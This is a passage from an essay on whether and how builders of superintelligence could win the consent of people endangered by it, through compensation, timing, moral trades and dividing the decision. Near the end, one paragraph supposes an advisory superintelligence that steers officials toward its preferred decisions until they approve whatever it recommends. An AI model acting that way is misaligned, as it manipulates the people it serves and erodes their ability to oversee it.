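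Payments from builders to the countries they endanger would be easier to organise than payments in the other direction, because the builders are few and rich and nobody would have to persuade a hundred governments to contribute. But donors to the ozone fund and to Ecuador paid to reduce danger, so neither precedent shows that builders would pay for permission to create more of it. A builder also has little reason to pay for permission it does not need.

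## When no payment is enough

A builder could pay objectors only before a catastrophe, and most of what it could offer would not exist unless superintelligence worked. Objectors therefore have to weigh a better life, if they survive, against the chance of losing the life they have.

People often accept small risks of death in exchange for money. A worker who wants $1,000 more for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $10 million. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats that as a typical figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live. That is about $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year. But the figure applies only to small risks, since extending it to large ones would imply that people would accept certain death for $10 million.

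### The largest risk that money can cover

Set the value of being dead at zero and a person's present consumption at 1, and let u(c) be the value of a year lived at consumption c. The person will accept a risk p of immediate death in return for consuming c from then on only if

(1 − p) × u(c) ≥ u(1), which means p ≤ 1 − u(1)/u(c).

To justify a risk of 10 per cent, a payment must make life at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as valuable as it is now. Each extra dollar adds less to the value of a year than the one before. If that value has a ceiling U, no payment can justify a risk above 1 − u(1)/U, where u(1) is the value of a year without the payment.

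Whether the value of a year of life has a ceiling depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which Jones measures with a number called γ. When γ is 2, the value of a year is 7 − 1/c, which never reaches 7. When γ is 1, it is 6 + ln c, which rises without limit, though very slowly. At present consumption (c = 1), both formulas value a year of life at six years' consumption, but they give very different prices for large risks.

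| Risk of death | Consumption needed if u = 7 − 1/c | Consumption needed if u = 6 + ln c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.06 times the present level | 1.06 times |
| 5% | 1.46 times | 1.37 times |
| 10% | 3 times | 1.95 times |
| 14% | 43 times | 2.7 times |
| 20% | No amount is enough | 4.5 times |
| 40% | No amount is enough | 55 times |

With the first formula, no payment can justify a risk above 1/7, or about 14.3 per cent, and the payment required rises steeply as the risk approaches that limit. An average American would want about $3.2 million over 40 years to accept a 10 per cent risk, and about $67 million to accept 14 per cent. With the second formula, a tenfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of about 28 per cent, and a large enough payment would justify any risk short of certainty.

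Nozick suspected that some injuries are beyond compensation, and the ceiling means that some risks are too. In the worked example of the safety test, the objector put the danger at 40 per cent without the test and 1.5 per cent with it. If its citizens valued consumption according to the first formula, no sum could buy their consent to the untested project, but 10 per cent more consumption for life would buy their consent to the tested one. A builder may therefore have to make its project safer before any payment could win consent. Even Plan A might not be safe enough, since Kokotajlo estimates that it would leave a danger of roughly 15 per cent, just above the ceiling.

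Some researchers' estimates are higher still. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent within ten years, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts it at about 50 per cent without naming a period. Under the first formula, if "above 10 per cent" meant 11 or 12, money might persuade someone who shared Hubinger's view, but not someone who shared Irving's.

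The ceiling applies only to people who must be paid to accept a danger. An objector that expects a 40 per cent chance of death would give up as much as 71 per cent of its consumption to prevent building if the default is to build now, but would refuse any sum to allow it if the default is never to build. Surveys find that people demand several times as much to accept a danger as they would pay to avoid it, but here the gap is infinite, even for someone whose preferences are consistent.

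The 14 per cent figure depends on the assumed value of life. Someone who values a year of life at three years' consumption could be paid to accept a risk of up to 25 per cent. For someone who values it at twelve years' consumption, the limit is about 8 per cent. The limit also varies with income. By the same formula, it is 29 per cent for an American who consumes half the average and 7 per cent for one who consumes twice the average. Jones likewise expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to gamble on AI.

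That shouldn't encourage a builder to seek consent where it is cheapest. The formula also gives a negative value to any life lived on less than about $5,700 a year, which implies that those people would rather be dead. But many of them plainly want to go on living. The formula was fitted to average Americans, so it cannot set a fair price for a poor country's consent.

### How much risk Jones would accept

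Jones uses these formulas to ask when a society that wants the best for its members should stop using a dangerous AI. In his simplest model, the AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as the growth rate divided by the risk exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, that ratio is 10. A year of life is worth only 6 years of consumption at first, so the society uses the AI. Life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, and the society stops when the value reaches 10.

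With γ at 1, that takes 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the chance of extinction over that time is one in three. With γ at 2, the society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a total risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, the ratio is 5, and the society should not use the AI at all under either formula. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the argument, but they show that a small disagreement about the risk can change the recommendation from 40 years of development to none.

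In a second model, society runs the risk only once, when it adopts the AI. The alternative is ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year, so people still become richer without the AI. With γ at 2, Jones finds that society should accept a risk of at most 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and at most 7.1 per cent for immediate infinite consumption. The 7.1 per cent limit is half of 1/7, because ordinary growth would in time provide about half of what infinite consumption adds. With γ at 3, the limits fall to 1.9 and 2.6 per cent. With γ at 1 or below, infinite consumption justifies any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

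In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones turned from accepting the risk to paying to reduce it. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over 20 years, that sum could justify spending about 5 per cent of national income a year, provided that the money reduced the danger. Valuing life this highly raises the compensation people would need to consent to the risk, but it also strengthens the case for funding safety research.

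### Longer life as the payment

Extra money is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life may not be. In Jones's second model, an AI that also halved the death rate, from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With γ at 2 and growth of 10 per cent a year, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9 per cent to 29 per cent. The compensation and the harm now both affect how long people live, since a person gives up some chance of being alive soon for a better chance of being alive later.

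Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. People alive today have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability p of killing everyone, it therefore increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97 per cent.

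The result depends heavily on expecting 1,400 years and valuing them all equally. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent. If people value each future year 3 per cent less than the one before, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years now and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent. Bostrom recognises that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and his later models allow for that reluctance.

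Better medicine without superintelligence would lower the limit further. If AI tools short of superintelligence doubled people's remaining years from 40 to 80, the limit would be about 28 per cent at the same 3 per cent discount rate. An objector who wants to live longer therefore has a reason to bargain for an interim period with only these tools, which might provide part of the payment without the risk from superintelligence.

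### Why the old and the young want different dates

People can also launch later, after researchers have made the technology safer. Waiting lowers the risk at launch, but some people die before the launch happens. In Bostrom's basic model, the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying now, m₁ is the chance after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. Someone with about 10 years to live would wait only four months and launch at a risk of 48 per cent. Someone with 60 years left would wait nearly 13 years, until the risk was down to 13 per cent.

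The two could agree about the danger, the pace of research and the value of life, and still want dates more than 12 years apart. Bostrom expects sick and poor people to prefer earlier dates too, because they have less to lose. Every year of delay that a negotiator wins for the young therefore leaves some of the old worse off, and they could ask for compensation of their own, for which better medical care would suit them more than money.

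The appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best delay for people as a whole at 11.3 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent, falls by a tenth each year, and people discount the future at 3 per cent. The risk at launch would still be about 15 per cent. If safety research halved the risk each year, the best delay would be under four years.

Bostrom thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Before a system exists, researchers can only study weaker ones and guess at what will carry over. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He therefore expects weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then perhaps a year of fast progress, and much less after that. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the capability quickly and then pausing, usually for months or a few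 years, before full deployment.

That advice suits a builder better than an objector. The builder already has the system when the pause begins, and a rival, a thief or an impatient government could end the pause early. Bostrom acknowledges that pauses can go wrong, but the failures he lists include a pause that never ends as well as one that drives the work underground. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

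### Children and people not yet born

Bostrom restricts the calculation to the interests of people alive today. The mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that this leaves out the future generations whom Bostrom's earlier work put first. He also thinks Bostrom replaces what people want with what would maximise their well-being. Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 per cent risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000.

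Parents' concern for their living children changes the 97 per cent limit less than one might expect. A child with 70 years ahead would also gain the chance of 1,400, so the same arithmetic gives that child a limit of 95 per cent. But the child would want a later launch, and a grandparent might want to wait for the child's sake. Bostrom replies that children also care about their parents and grandparents, who cannot wait, and thinks the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out.

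Longer lives for the present generation do not satisfy a concern for people who do not yet exist. Suppose a person values humanity's survival at an extra w a year, and no payment can increase w. With the formula 7 − 1/c, the person compares (1 − p)(7 + w) with 6 + w, so the largest risk that money can compensate for is 1/(7 + w). If the person cares about humanity's future as much as about their own present life, w is 6 and the limit falls from 14 per cent to about 8 per cent.

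The same adjustment to Bostrom's calculation gives a limit of 1,360/(1,400 + w), where w is the value the person places on humanity's survival, measured in years of their own life. For the limit to fall to 10 per cent, w would have to be 12,200 years, about 300 times the 40 they expect to live. People who give weight to all the generations that might follow could easily value survival that highly. Others would value it far less, so the argument depends largely on how much ordinary people care about the distant future.

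In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, Matthew Barnett disputes the case for letting the interests of future people settle the matter. Bostrom once estimated that a future in space could support more than 10²³ human lives, so many that even a tiny risk of extinction would outweigh the interests of the billions alive now. Barnett objects that this argument assumes a danger that would permanently end all intelligent life on Earth, as a massive asteroid might, whereas a superintelligence that killed everyone would itself remain. His objection works for someone who cares only whether intelligence survives, but not for a parent who wants human descendants.

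The calculations also treat a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel the two are different, and that this could justify accepting less risk. If only 10 per cent died, the survivors could mourn the dead, raise children and carry on what earlier generations began. The equivalence also implies that if a 97 per cent chance of extinction were acceptable, it would be just as acceptable to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom does not endorse that, and he has said that the simple model leaves out many considerations.

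Some outcomes may be worse than death, such as permanent subjection to whoever controls the superintelligence. Setting the value of death at zero leaves these out. If the bad outcome has a value of −d instead of zero, the limit in the first formula becomes 1/(7 + d), so fear of tyranny lowers the limit just as concern for posterity does. The 1,400 years are also not guaranteed to everyone, and a person who expects the treatment to go to the rich is being asked to accept the risk without compensation.

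Häggström also notices that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, which might be too much, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before superintelligence is built. Calculating that people would benefit is not the same as getting their permission, though the calculation could help a builder decide what to offer them when asking for it.

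### When money makes people less willing

All these calculations assume that a payment, even an inadequate one, makes a proposal more attractive. In *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997), the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee report the opposite result from a 1993 survey in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village being considered as a site for storing radioactive waste. Of 305 residents, 50.8 per cent said they would accept the facility. When the interviewers asked them again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident each year, support dropped to 24.6 per cent.

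The size of the offer made little difference. Interviewers offered each resident $2,175, $4,350 or $6,525 a year. When they raised the offer to those who had refused, only one person changed their mind. In six communities in north-eastern Switzerland that were candidates for another waste store, compensation reduced support from 41 to 27 per cent. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee concluded that many people had been willing to accept the waste as a civic duty, and that the payment made accepting it a commercial transaction instead.

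The survey has obvious weaknesses. Everyone heard the offer second, so some people may have reacted to being asked again, and nobody stood to receive any money. Attempts to win consent elsewhere have had mixed results. In Nevada, where the US government wanted to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues offered residents hypothetical tax rebates of $1,000 to $5,000 a year for 20 years. The rebates did not significantly raise support, but they did not halve it either.

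South Korea provides the best evidence against a general rule. After fierce protests had defeated earlier plans, the government offered 300 billion won, then about $300 million, and other benefits to a community that would accept the less radioactive part of its nuclear waste. Four places competed in local votes in November 2005, and Gyeongju won with almost 90 per cent in favour. Unlike the Swiss villagers, these voters were deciding about real money. Blood donation shows a similar difference between surveys and practice. Early critics warned that rewards would drive donors away, but *Economic Rewards to Motivate Blood Donations* (2013), a review of field studies by Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim, found that 18 of 19 rewards increased donations.

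The Swiss finding only partly applies to superintelligence. Switzerland had to put its existing waste somewhere, so a villager could see accepting it as a duty. Few people feel a duty to accept superintelligence, so a payment has less sense of duty to weaken. That could change if a government presented the project as a matter of national survival and then offered its citizens cash. The Korean votes are encouraging for builders, but each town could refuse and stay safe, and the danger was far smaller. A country that will face the risk even if it refuses may see the same offer as an attempt to buy its silence.

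### Sacred values

Some people refuse on principle to trade certain things for money. Psychologists call such a commitment a sacred value, whether or not it is religious. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki tested how people react to peace deals that involve sacred values. They questioned 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Among the settlers, 46 per cent held that Jews should never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit.

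The researchers randomly assigned people to read different versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one version, they would give up something important, such as land in the settlers' case or the right of return in the refugees'. Another version added a large material benefit, which for the settlers was $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third replaced the money with a symbolic sacrifice by the other side. For example, the settlers read that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return.

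Among people who considered the land or the right sacred, the money increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the symbolic concession reduced both. People who considered it important but not sacred did not react to the money this way. Payments therefore backfired only with the people whose opposition is hardest to overcome.

A symbolic concession may start negotiations but not be enough to finish them. Atran, Robert Axelrod and Richard Davis interviewed leaders on both sides for *Sacred Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (2007). Mousa Abu Marzouk, a senior figure in Hamas, rejected the idea of selling Palestinian claims. He said an Israeli apology would be an important beginning, but something would still have to be done about the lost houses and land.

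*Sacred Values and Conflict over Iran's Nuclear Program* (2010), by Morteza Dehghani, Atran and others, found a similar reaction. A minority of the Iranians questioned treated nuclear energy as sacred, and offers of economic benefits made these people angrier about giving it up. The same was not true of nuclear weapons. The sample was small, and the study was a follow-up by an overlapping team, not an independent replication. Still, it suggests that an offer of payment could offend a builder as much as an objector. A country that came to see superintelligence as proof of its independence might be insulted by an offer of money to stop building it.

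*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) found that people who said they would not trade a value at any price often relented when the harm to it was small or unlikely enough. They had stated a rule without thinking of the exceptions. Most people have thought far less about superintelligence than Israelis and Palestinians have about land, so many objections to it that seem absolute may have exceptions too.

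People who reject a handover to AI on principle are the closest parallel, since offering them a share of the profits might confirm their suspicion that the builders think everything is for sale. A company could instead publicly acknowledge that it has no right to risk other people's lives without their consent, or give up a claim it cares about, such as the right to decide alone when to deploy. We can only guess whether such a gesture would work, since the experiments studied long conflicts in which each side knew what the other held sacred.

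An objector who refuses a large sum doesn't necessarily hold a sacred value. Someone who puts the danger at 40 per cent and values money as in the first formula will also turn down every offer, out of ordinary self-interest. A negotiator can distinguish the two by asking, before mentioning money, whether the objector would still object if the danger were 1 per cent, or zero. If not, the negotiator should discuss safety before payment. If the objection would remain, offering more money probably won't help and may do harm.

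## Trades between people with different moral views

An objector who refuses money might still accept a concession on another moral question. Ord illustrates this with two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on modern farms. Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, and wishes Victoria gave more than her $100 or so a year. He doesn't think animals matter morally, but he likes many vegetarian dishes and eats meat mainly for convenience. They agree that he will give up meat for as long as she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. For a small sacrifice, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year sent to people who need it. Victoria would not have given that much just to fight poverty, but getting Paul to give up meat roughly doubles what she does for animals.

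People who take opposite sides on an issue can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against a gun control bill, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. Since the donations would roughly cancel out, they agree to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can work even if they think one campaign is more effective than the other. If Rebecca believes that her side achieves twice as much per dollar as Christopher's, the two original donations together would help her cause as much as a single $500 donation to her campaign. She should still take the deal if a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as it would in her campaign.

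A company might plan to spend $10 million lobbying against a ban on superintelligence while a campaign group plans to spend the same amount lobbying for it. They might both prefer to put the combined $20 million into research on making AI safe. They would still disagree about the ban, and it would be about as likely to pass as if both had lobbied.

Ord calls these pure moral trades, because both parties think the result is morally better. In a mixed trade, one party gains in some other way. For instance, Victoria might pay a stranger who doesn't care about animals to stop eating meat. A foundation that paid an AI company to wait would also be making a mixed trade. Two charities that swap a car for a new website are not making a moral trade, since they could make that swap even if they agreed about everything.

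### Lotteries and side payments

Sometimes every available option leaves one party worse off than the default. Ord imagines two people who each plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on their own project. They would achieve far more by working together, but each thinks that helping with the other's project would be slightly worse than working alone. Suppose that each values an afternoon alone at 10, joint work on their own project at 30 and joint work on the other's at 8. Neither would agree to help the other outright, but both would agree to toss a coin to choose the project, because an even chance of 30 or 8 is worth 19. They would also accept an uneven lottery, as long as each had more than one chance in eleven of winning.

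A side payment may be better still. Anna and Ben could work on Anna's project, and in return Anna could move some of her donations to a charity that Ben prefers. If she counts the move as a loss of 4 and he counts it as a gain of 14, she ends up with 26 and he ends up with 22, which both prefer to the coin flip.

The coin flip works for Anna and Ben because they are so much more productive together that there is a gain to share. A lottery between building superintelligence and never building it would not help the builder and objector in the earlier examples. Any increase in the chance of building is better for the builder and worse for the objector, so one of them would refuse the lottery whatever the default is. They need a side payment or a third option, such as staged development.

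### Two kinds of trust

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle to moral trade is a lack of trust, and he distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing what it promised. Victoria, for example, cannot watch everything Paul eats. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc uses a simple model to show how tempting cheating can be. A Democrat and a Republican each have $100, which they can give to their own party or to conserving public parks. Each gains 1 point for every dollar given to their own party, loses 1 point for every dollar given to the other party, and gains 0.5 points for every dollar given to the parks.

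Each ends up with 0 if both give to their parties, and with 100 if both give to the parks. But if the Republican keeps the deal and the Democrat secretly gives to her party, she gets 150 and he gets −50. The more she cares about her party, the more she gains by cheating.

In ordinary commerce, traders can guard against cheating by showing each other receipts and ending the deal if one of them cheats. This gives both a reason to keep their promises if they expect the deal to continue. Each can also deposit money that they lose if they break their promise.

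Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would not have done the same thing without the deal. If Paul was about to become a vegetarian anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the trade. This kind of trust matters a lot in a moral trade but hardly at all in a shop, because a greengrocer would not have given the vegetables away. Contract law cannot help, and even Paul may not know what he would have eaten next year without the deal. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year, and between friends or people of known character.

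A deal over superintelligence would last much longer than a year, and the parties would seldom be friends. A company might offer to delay a system by two years when its engineers needed two more years to finish it anyway. Inspectors could count its chips and confirm that it had kept its promise, but they could not find out what it would have done without the deal. An objector gets more for its concession if the builder gives up something it visibly has, such as a finished model or a data centre already in use.

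Attempts to organise moral trades among strangers have been small. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with Democrats in safe ones, so that each could vote for the other's candidate where that vote would do more good. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were lawful. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. Ord says that the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the legal questions and could give no clear advice, but Pelc says that the Commission eventually approved the idea and that Repledge lacked the money to go ahead.

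### Who would accept a moral trade

In 2024 Pelc asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they were about to give $100 to a political cause and had met Taylor, who was about to give $100 to the opposite one. Pelc then asked whether they would agree that both should give to a charity, such as a children's hospital, instead. When the causes were the two main parties, 86 per cent said yes, compared with 73 per cent when they were the two sides of the abortion debate. The most common worry was that Taylor would not keep the deal. Few thought they would be betraying their beliefs, though about three times as many thought this over abortion as over the parties.

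Pelc then tried to make the trade less appealing by replacing the hospital with public parks. He surveyed 2,139 Democrats and Republicans in the last days of the presidential campaign, and about 83 per cent still accepted. Strong partisans accepted less often (78 per cent) than moderates (88 per cent), but the strength of the other person's commitment made no clear difference.

Those figures are high, but the money was imaginary and the paper is an early draft. The people opposed to abortion were also only asked to stop funding a campaign if the other side stopped too, not to permit anything they thought wrong. That is much more like the deal between rival lobbyists than like consent to superintelligence.

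Pelc reminded some people beforehand that members of Congress trade votes on each other's bills, expecting this to make the deal with Taylor seem more acceptable. The reminder made it seem less acceptable, mainly to people who judge an act by duty rather than by its results. Many of those who object to superintelligence on principle presumably reason the same way, so presenting their consent as normal politics could backfire.

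Pelc also tested whether a completed trade makes opponents more tolerant of each other, which could help a long agreement last. The effect was not statistically significant in the early draft, but the abstract of another version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may reduce polarisation. Polarisation makes trading harder, because a trade needs a second issue on which the parties do not clash. If opinions about superintelligence came to follow party lines, builders and objectors would have fewer such issues to trade on.

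### Satisfying several moral views at once

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill consider trades over what becomes of the universe. They imagine that most people hold ordinary moral views, on which a flourishing civilisation in the Milky Way would be about as good as anything could be. A smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible and so value every additional galaxy. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want.

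Suppose a billion galaxies are within reach, each side values complete control at 100, and the Milky Way alone is worth 99 to the first group. The utilitarians value all galaxies equally, so they would lose only a billionth of the total value by giving up the Milky Way. If the two sides instead fought for everything with equal chances of winning, each could expect only 50.

The deal can work even when one side is very weak. If the first group had only a 1 per cent chance of winning, the utilitarians could expect 99 from a fight, so they would still gain by conceding the Milky Way to be certain of the rest. But they might not concede all of it, because the first group would accept anything worth more than 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill think views of this kind could be satisfied almost completely while others give up very little, and want people to aim for that.

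No such deal is available if both sides want everything. Suppose two groups value every galaxy equally, but one wants to fill them with pleasure and the other with works of art. If all the galaxies together are worth 100 to each group, an equal division is worth 50 to each, the same as an even chance of winning them all. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes an agent that might even prefer to fight, because it thinks a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. For that agent, half of all matter is worth only a quarter as much as the whole.

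| The two views | An even chance of everything | An agreed division |
|---|---|---|
| One is nearly satisfied by the Milky Way, the other values all galaxies equally | 50 and 50 | 99 and almost 100 |
| Both value all galaxies equally and want different things done with them | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Both think twice as much matter is four times as valuable | 50 and 50 | 25 and 25 |

Two groups that each want all the resources can still gain from a trade if the same resources can serve both. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of people who are both blissful and wise. Two groups that both think worship matters most, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even though their views are similar.

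Tomasik applied the same reasoning to a race for artificial general intelligence between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. The ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while the welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if that means eliminating most habitats. Suppose each side has an even chance of building the AI first and imposing its values. If winning is worth 100 to each side and losing is worth 0, each has an expected value of 50. They could instead agree to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals do not need. They would keep some of every species and add lifelike robots that feel no pain. Tomasik guesses that each side would value this compromise at about 60.

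As in the earlier bargains, the terms depend on how much power each side has and what it expects to happen without a deal. Ecologists with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race would turn down 60 per cent, and if each side put its own chance of winning at 70 per cent, neither would accept 60.

According to Forethought's essay, many of the obstacles should shrink once superintelligence exists. It could make unbreakable contracts and find trades that people would overlook, though threats between people with different moral views could undo much of the gain. But those deciding whether to permit superintelligence cannot use this help, because they would have to let it be built first and trust that the trades would follow.

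### Dividing the decision to build

In the galaxy example, each side does as it likes in its own part of the universe. It is less clear that people could divide the decision to build superintelligence this way. Wendt (2026), in *The Conduct of Politics*, quotes the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's view that politics begins when people need a common decision but disagree about what it should be. If they could split the question, they would not need a common decision. Some things divide badly, as in a story the philosopher Avishai Margalit (2009) tells in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* about Levi Eshkol, an Israeli prime minister famous for compromising, who asked for half tea and half coffee when offered a choice between them.

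The parties could divide the choice by time, agreeing that nobody builds superintelligence for 50 years and that anyone may build it afterwards. That would fully satisfy an objector who only wants to live out their life in a world that humans run. Some builders would lose almost nothing by waiting. For a total utilitarian who expects civilisation to last a billion years, a 50-year delay loses one part in 20 million of that future, provided the delay creates no new danger.

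For a company, a 50-year delay is practically a ban. At a discount rate of 15 per cent, a dollar of profit 50 years from now is worth about a tenth of a cent today, and everyone who signed the deal would have retired. The company would have to stop its research, lose its lead and trust a later generation to allow superintelligence to be built. That generation might not want it either, and would have had no part in choosing the date. An objector who thinks building superintelligence is always wrong would get only a postponement.

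If regions decided separately, some could stay free of superintelligence while others used it, which could reduce the number of people whose wishes are overruled. For example, if 70 per cent of people in one country and 30 per cent in another of equal population favoured building, a single decision for both would overrule half of them. If each country decided for itself, only 30 per cent would live under a policy they opposed, and some of them could move.

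How much a free region is worth to an objector depends on the scope of the objection. Pelc distinguishes beliefs about how the believer should live from beliefs about how everyone should live. A Jewish and a Christian colleague can swap shifts so that each keeps their own holy days, and neither minds what the other does on those days. A free region could likewise satisfy an objector who wants to live in a community that humans govern, but not one who thinks that humanity as a whole must not hand over its affairs.

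Besides keeping its systems out of the region, the builder would have to protect the region's air, climate and borders for as long as the deal lasted, and refrain from using its superior technology to buy the land or persuade the inhabitants to give up. It would also have to admit people who wanted to leave, including children born in the region who later wanted a medical treatment available only outside it. A superintelligence that reliably respected all these limits would already be safe in most of the ways that matter. If it were not safe, the border would not protect the region from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

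The division could also extend into space, with objectors keeping Earth and builders taking their superintelligence elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that some people may care much more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies. A total utilitarian would lose very little by giving up Earth. But for now the first superintelligence could only be built on Earth, so the objectors would bear the danger of the project before the builders left.

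Tomasik thinks the easiest time to divide up the universe is before anyone leaves to settle it. Once people have settled distant galaxies, each side would struggle to check on the other, because the settlers could destroy the inspectors. He suggests that supporters of both sides live in every region and watch each other. For a refuge on Earth, that would mean letting objectors live and work among the builders, with enough power to raise the alarm, and admitting some builders to the refuge, which its inhabitants might dislike.

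The third way is to decide separately for each kind of system. Tomasik imagines a company that trains robots with a highly effective algorithm that makes them suffer. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. This stops most of the suffering while letting the company keep the uses it values most.

A similar rule for superintelligence would make the interim period of tool-like AI permanent, so the builder would have to accept a substitute. A collection of specialised systems might provide most of the cures and discoveries a builder wants, but it would provide very little to a builder that wants a system able to run an economy or defeat a rival.

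The parties could instead limit what a superintelligence may decide. It could advise governments while people continued to pass the laws, judge the accused and command the armies. This would give those who object to a handover some of what they want. The builder would have to prevent the system from acting on its own and from steering officials towards the decisions it preferred. Even then, officials who found its advice always better than their own judgement might stop questioning it. After a generation they could be approving whatever it recommended, the outcome the objectors had tried to prevent.

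### What to offer someone who thinks building is wrong

A share in the results of superintelligence can satisfy objectors only if some result would make building it acceptable to them. In the galaxy example, the first group values the Milky Way at 99 compared with losing everything to the utilitarians. The group might still prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to this division.

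An objector who could accept building superintelligence in principle will do so if the share offered as compensation outweighs the expected loss. No share will persuade someone who believes that building it is wrong whatever the consequences, just as a stake in a slaughterhouse would not persuade someone who believes that killing animals for food is wrong.

Tomasik is an example of an objector who could accept a trade. He has serious reservations about space colonisation, mainly because it might spread suffering. But he is willing to let others pursue it because they care about it so much, and he hopes that in return they will maintain safeguards against suffering. Because he wants the project done differently, its supporters have something to offer him.

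According to Ord, someone who thinks building superintelligence is wrong in itself may still be able to trade. Many people believe they must not do some things, however good the results. If building superintelligence is one of those things, they cannot help to build it, but they can still bargain over what other people do. For example, a vegetarian who would not eat meat for any reward can still welcome a deal in which others eat less of it.

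A builder could offer to do less of what the objector condemns, for example by building fewer systems, starting later or permanently leaving some decisions to people. The builder could also offer not to involve the objector in the project. Someone who thinks it wrong to take part might accept a guarantee that their taxes will not pay for superintelligence and that nobody will train it on their writing, but that guarantee would mean little to someone who thinks nobody should build it.

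The builder might also make a concession on a different moral issue, as Paul did. If a religious group opposed both superintelligence and factory farming, a company with no strong views on meat could spend heavily on ending factory farming. People with sacred values may find such a concession less insulting than cash. In return, the group might stop campaigning against the company, or support a treaty that it would otherwise oppose as too permissive. It could do either without saying that building superintelligence is right.

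Some people would refuse to discuss such terms. Margalit describes two pictures of politics. In the economic picture, anything can be exchanged, so compromise is always possible. In the religious picture, some things are holy, and bargaining over them is itself a betrayal. He adds that a compromise recognises the other side's point of view as legitimate, and that this recognition can be harder to grant than any of the terms. An objector who thinks building superintelligence is a crime could reasonably fear that negotiating would make it look like an ordinary policy. The only thing a builder could offer that person is not to build, so if the builder refuses, no bargain is possible.

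### Rotten compromises

A trade can also be wrong because of what it does to other people. In *Moral Trade*, Ord concedes that a deal is only sure to improve the world according to the views of those who make it, and outsiders may think it makes the world worse. If there is an objectively correct morality, the deal may be bad by that standard too. Ord doubts that such harm would outweigh the benefits as long as people of all views take part, because many trades would also please outsiders. This argument is weaker for superintelligence, because a few governments and companies could make the deal while everyone else is exposed to the danger.

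Margalit thinks people must refuse some compromises whatever the consequences. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation that does not treat humans as humans. His example is the agreement on slavery in the United States Constitution. It allowed the importation of slaves until 1808 and obliged the free states to return people who had escaped to them. In effect, the founders divided the question by time and place on terms both sides could accept, without giving the enslaved any say.

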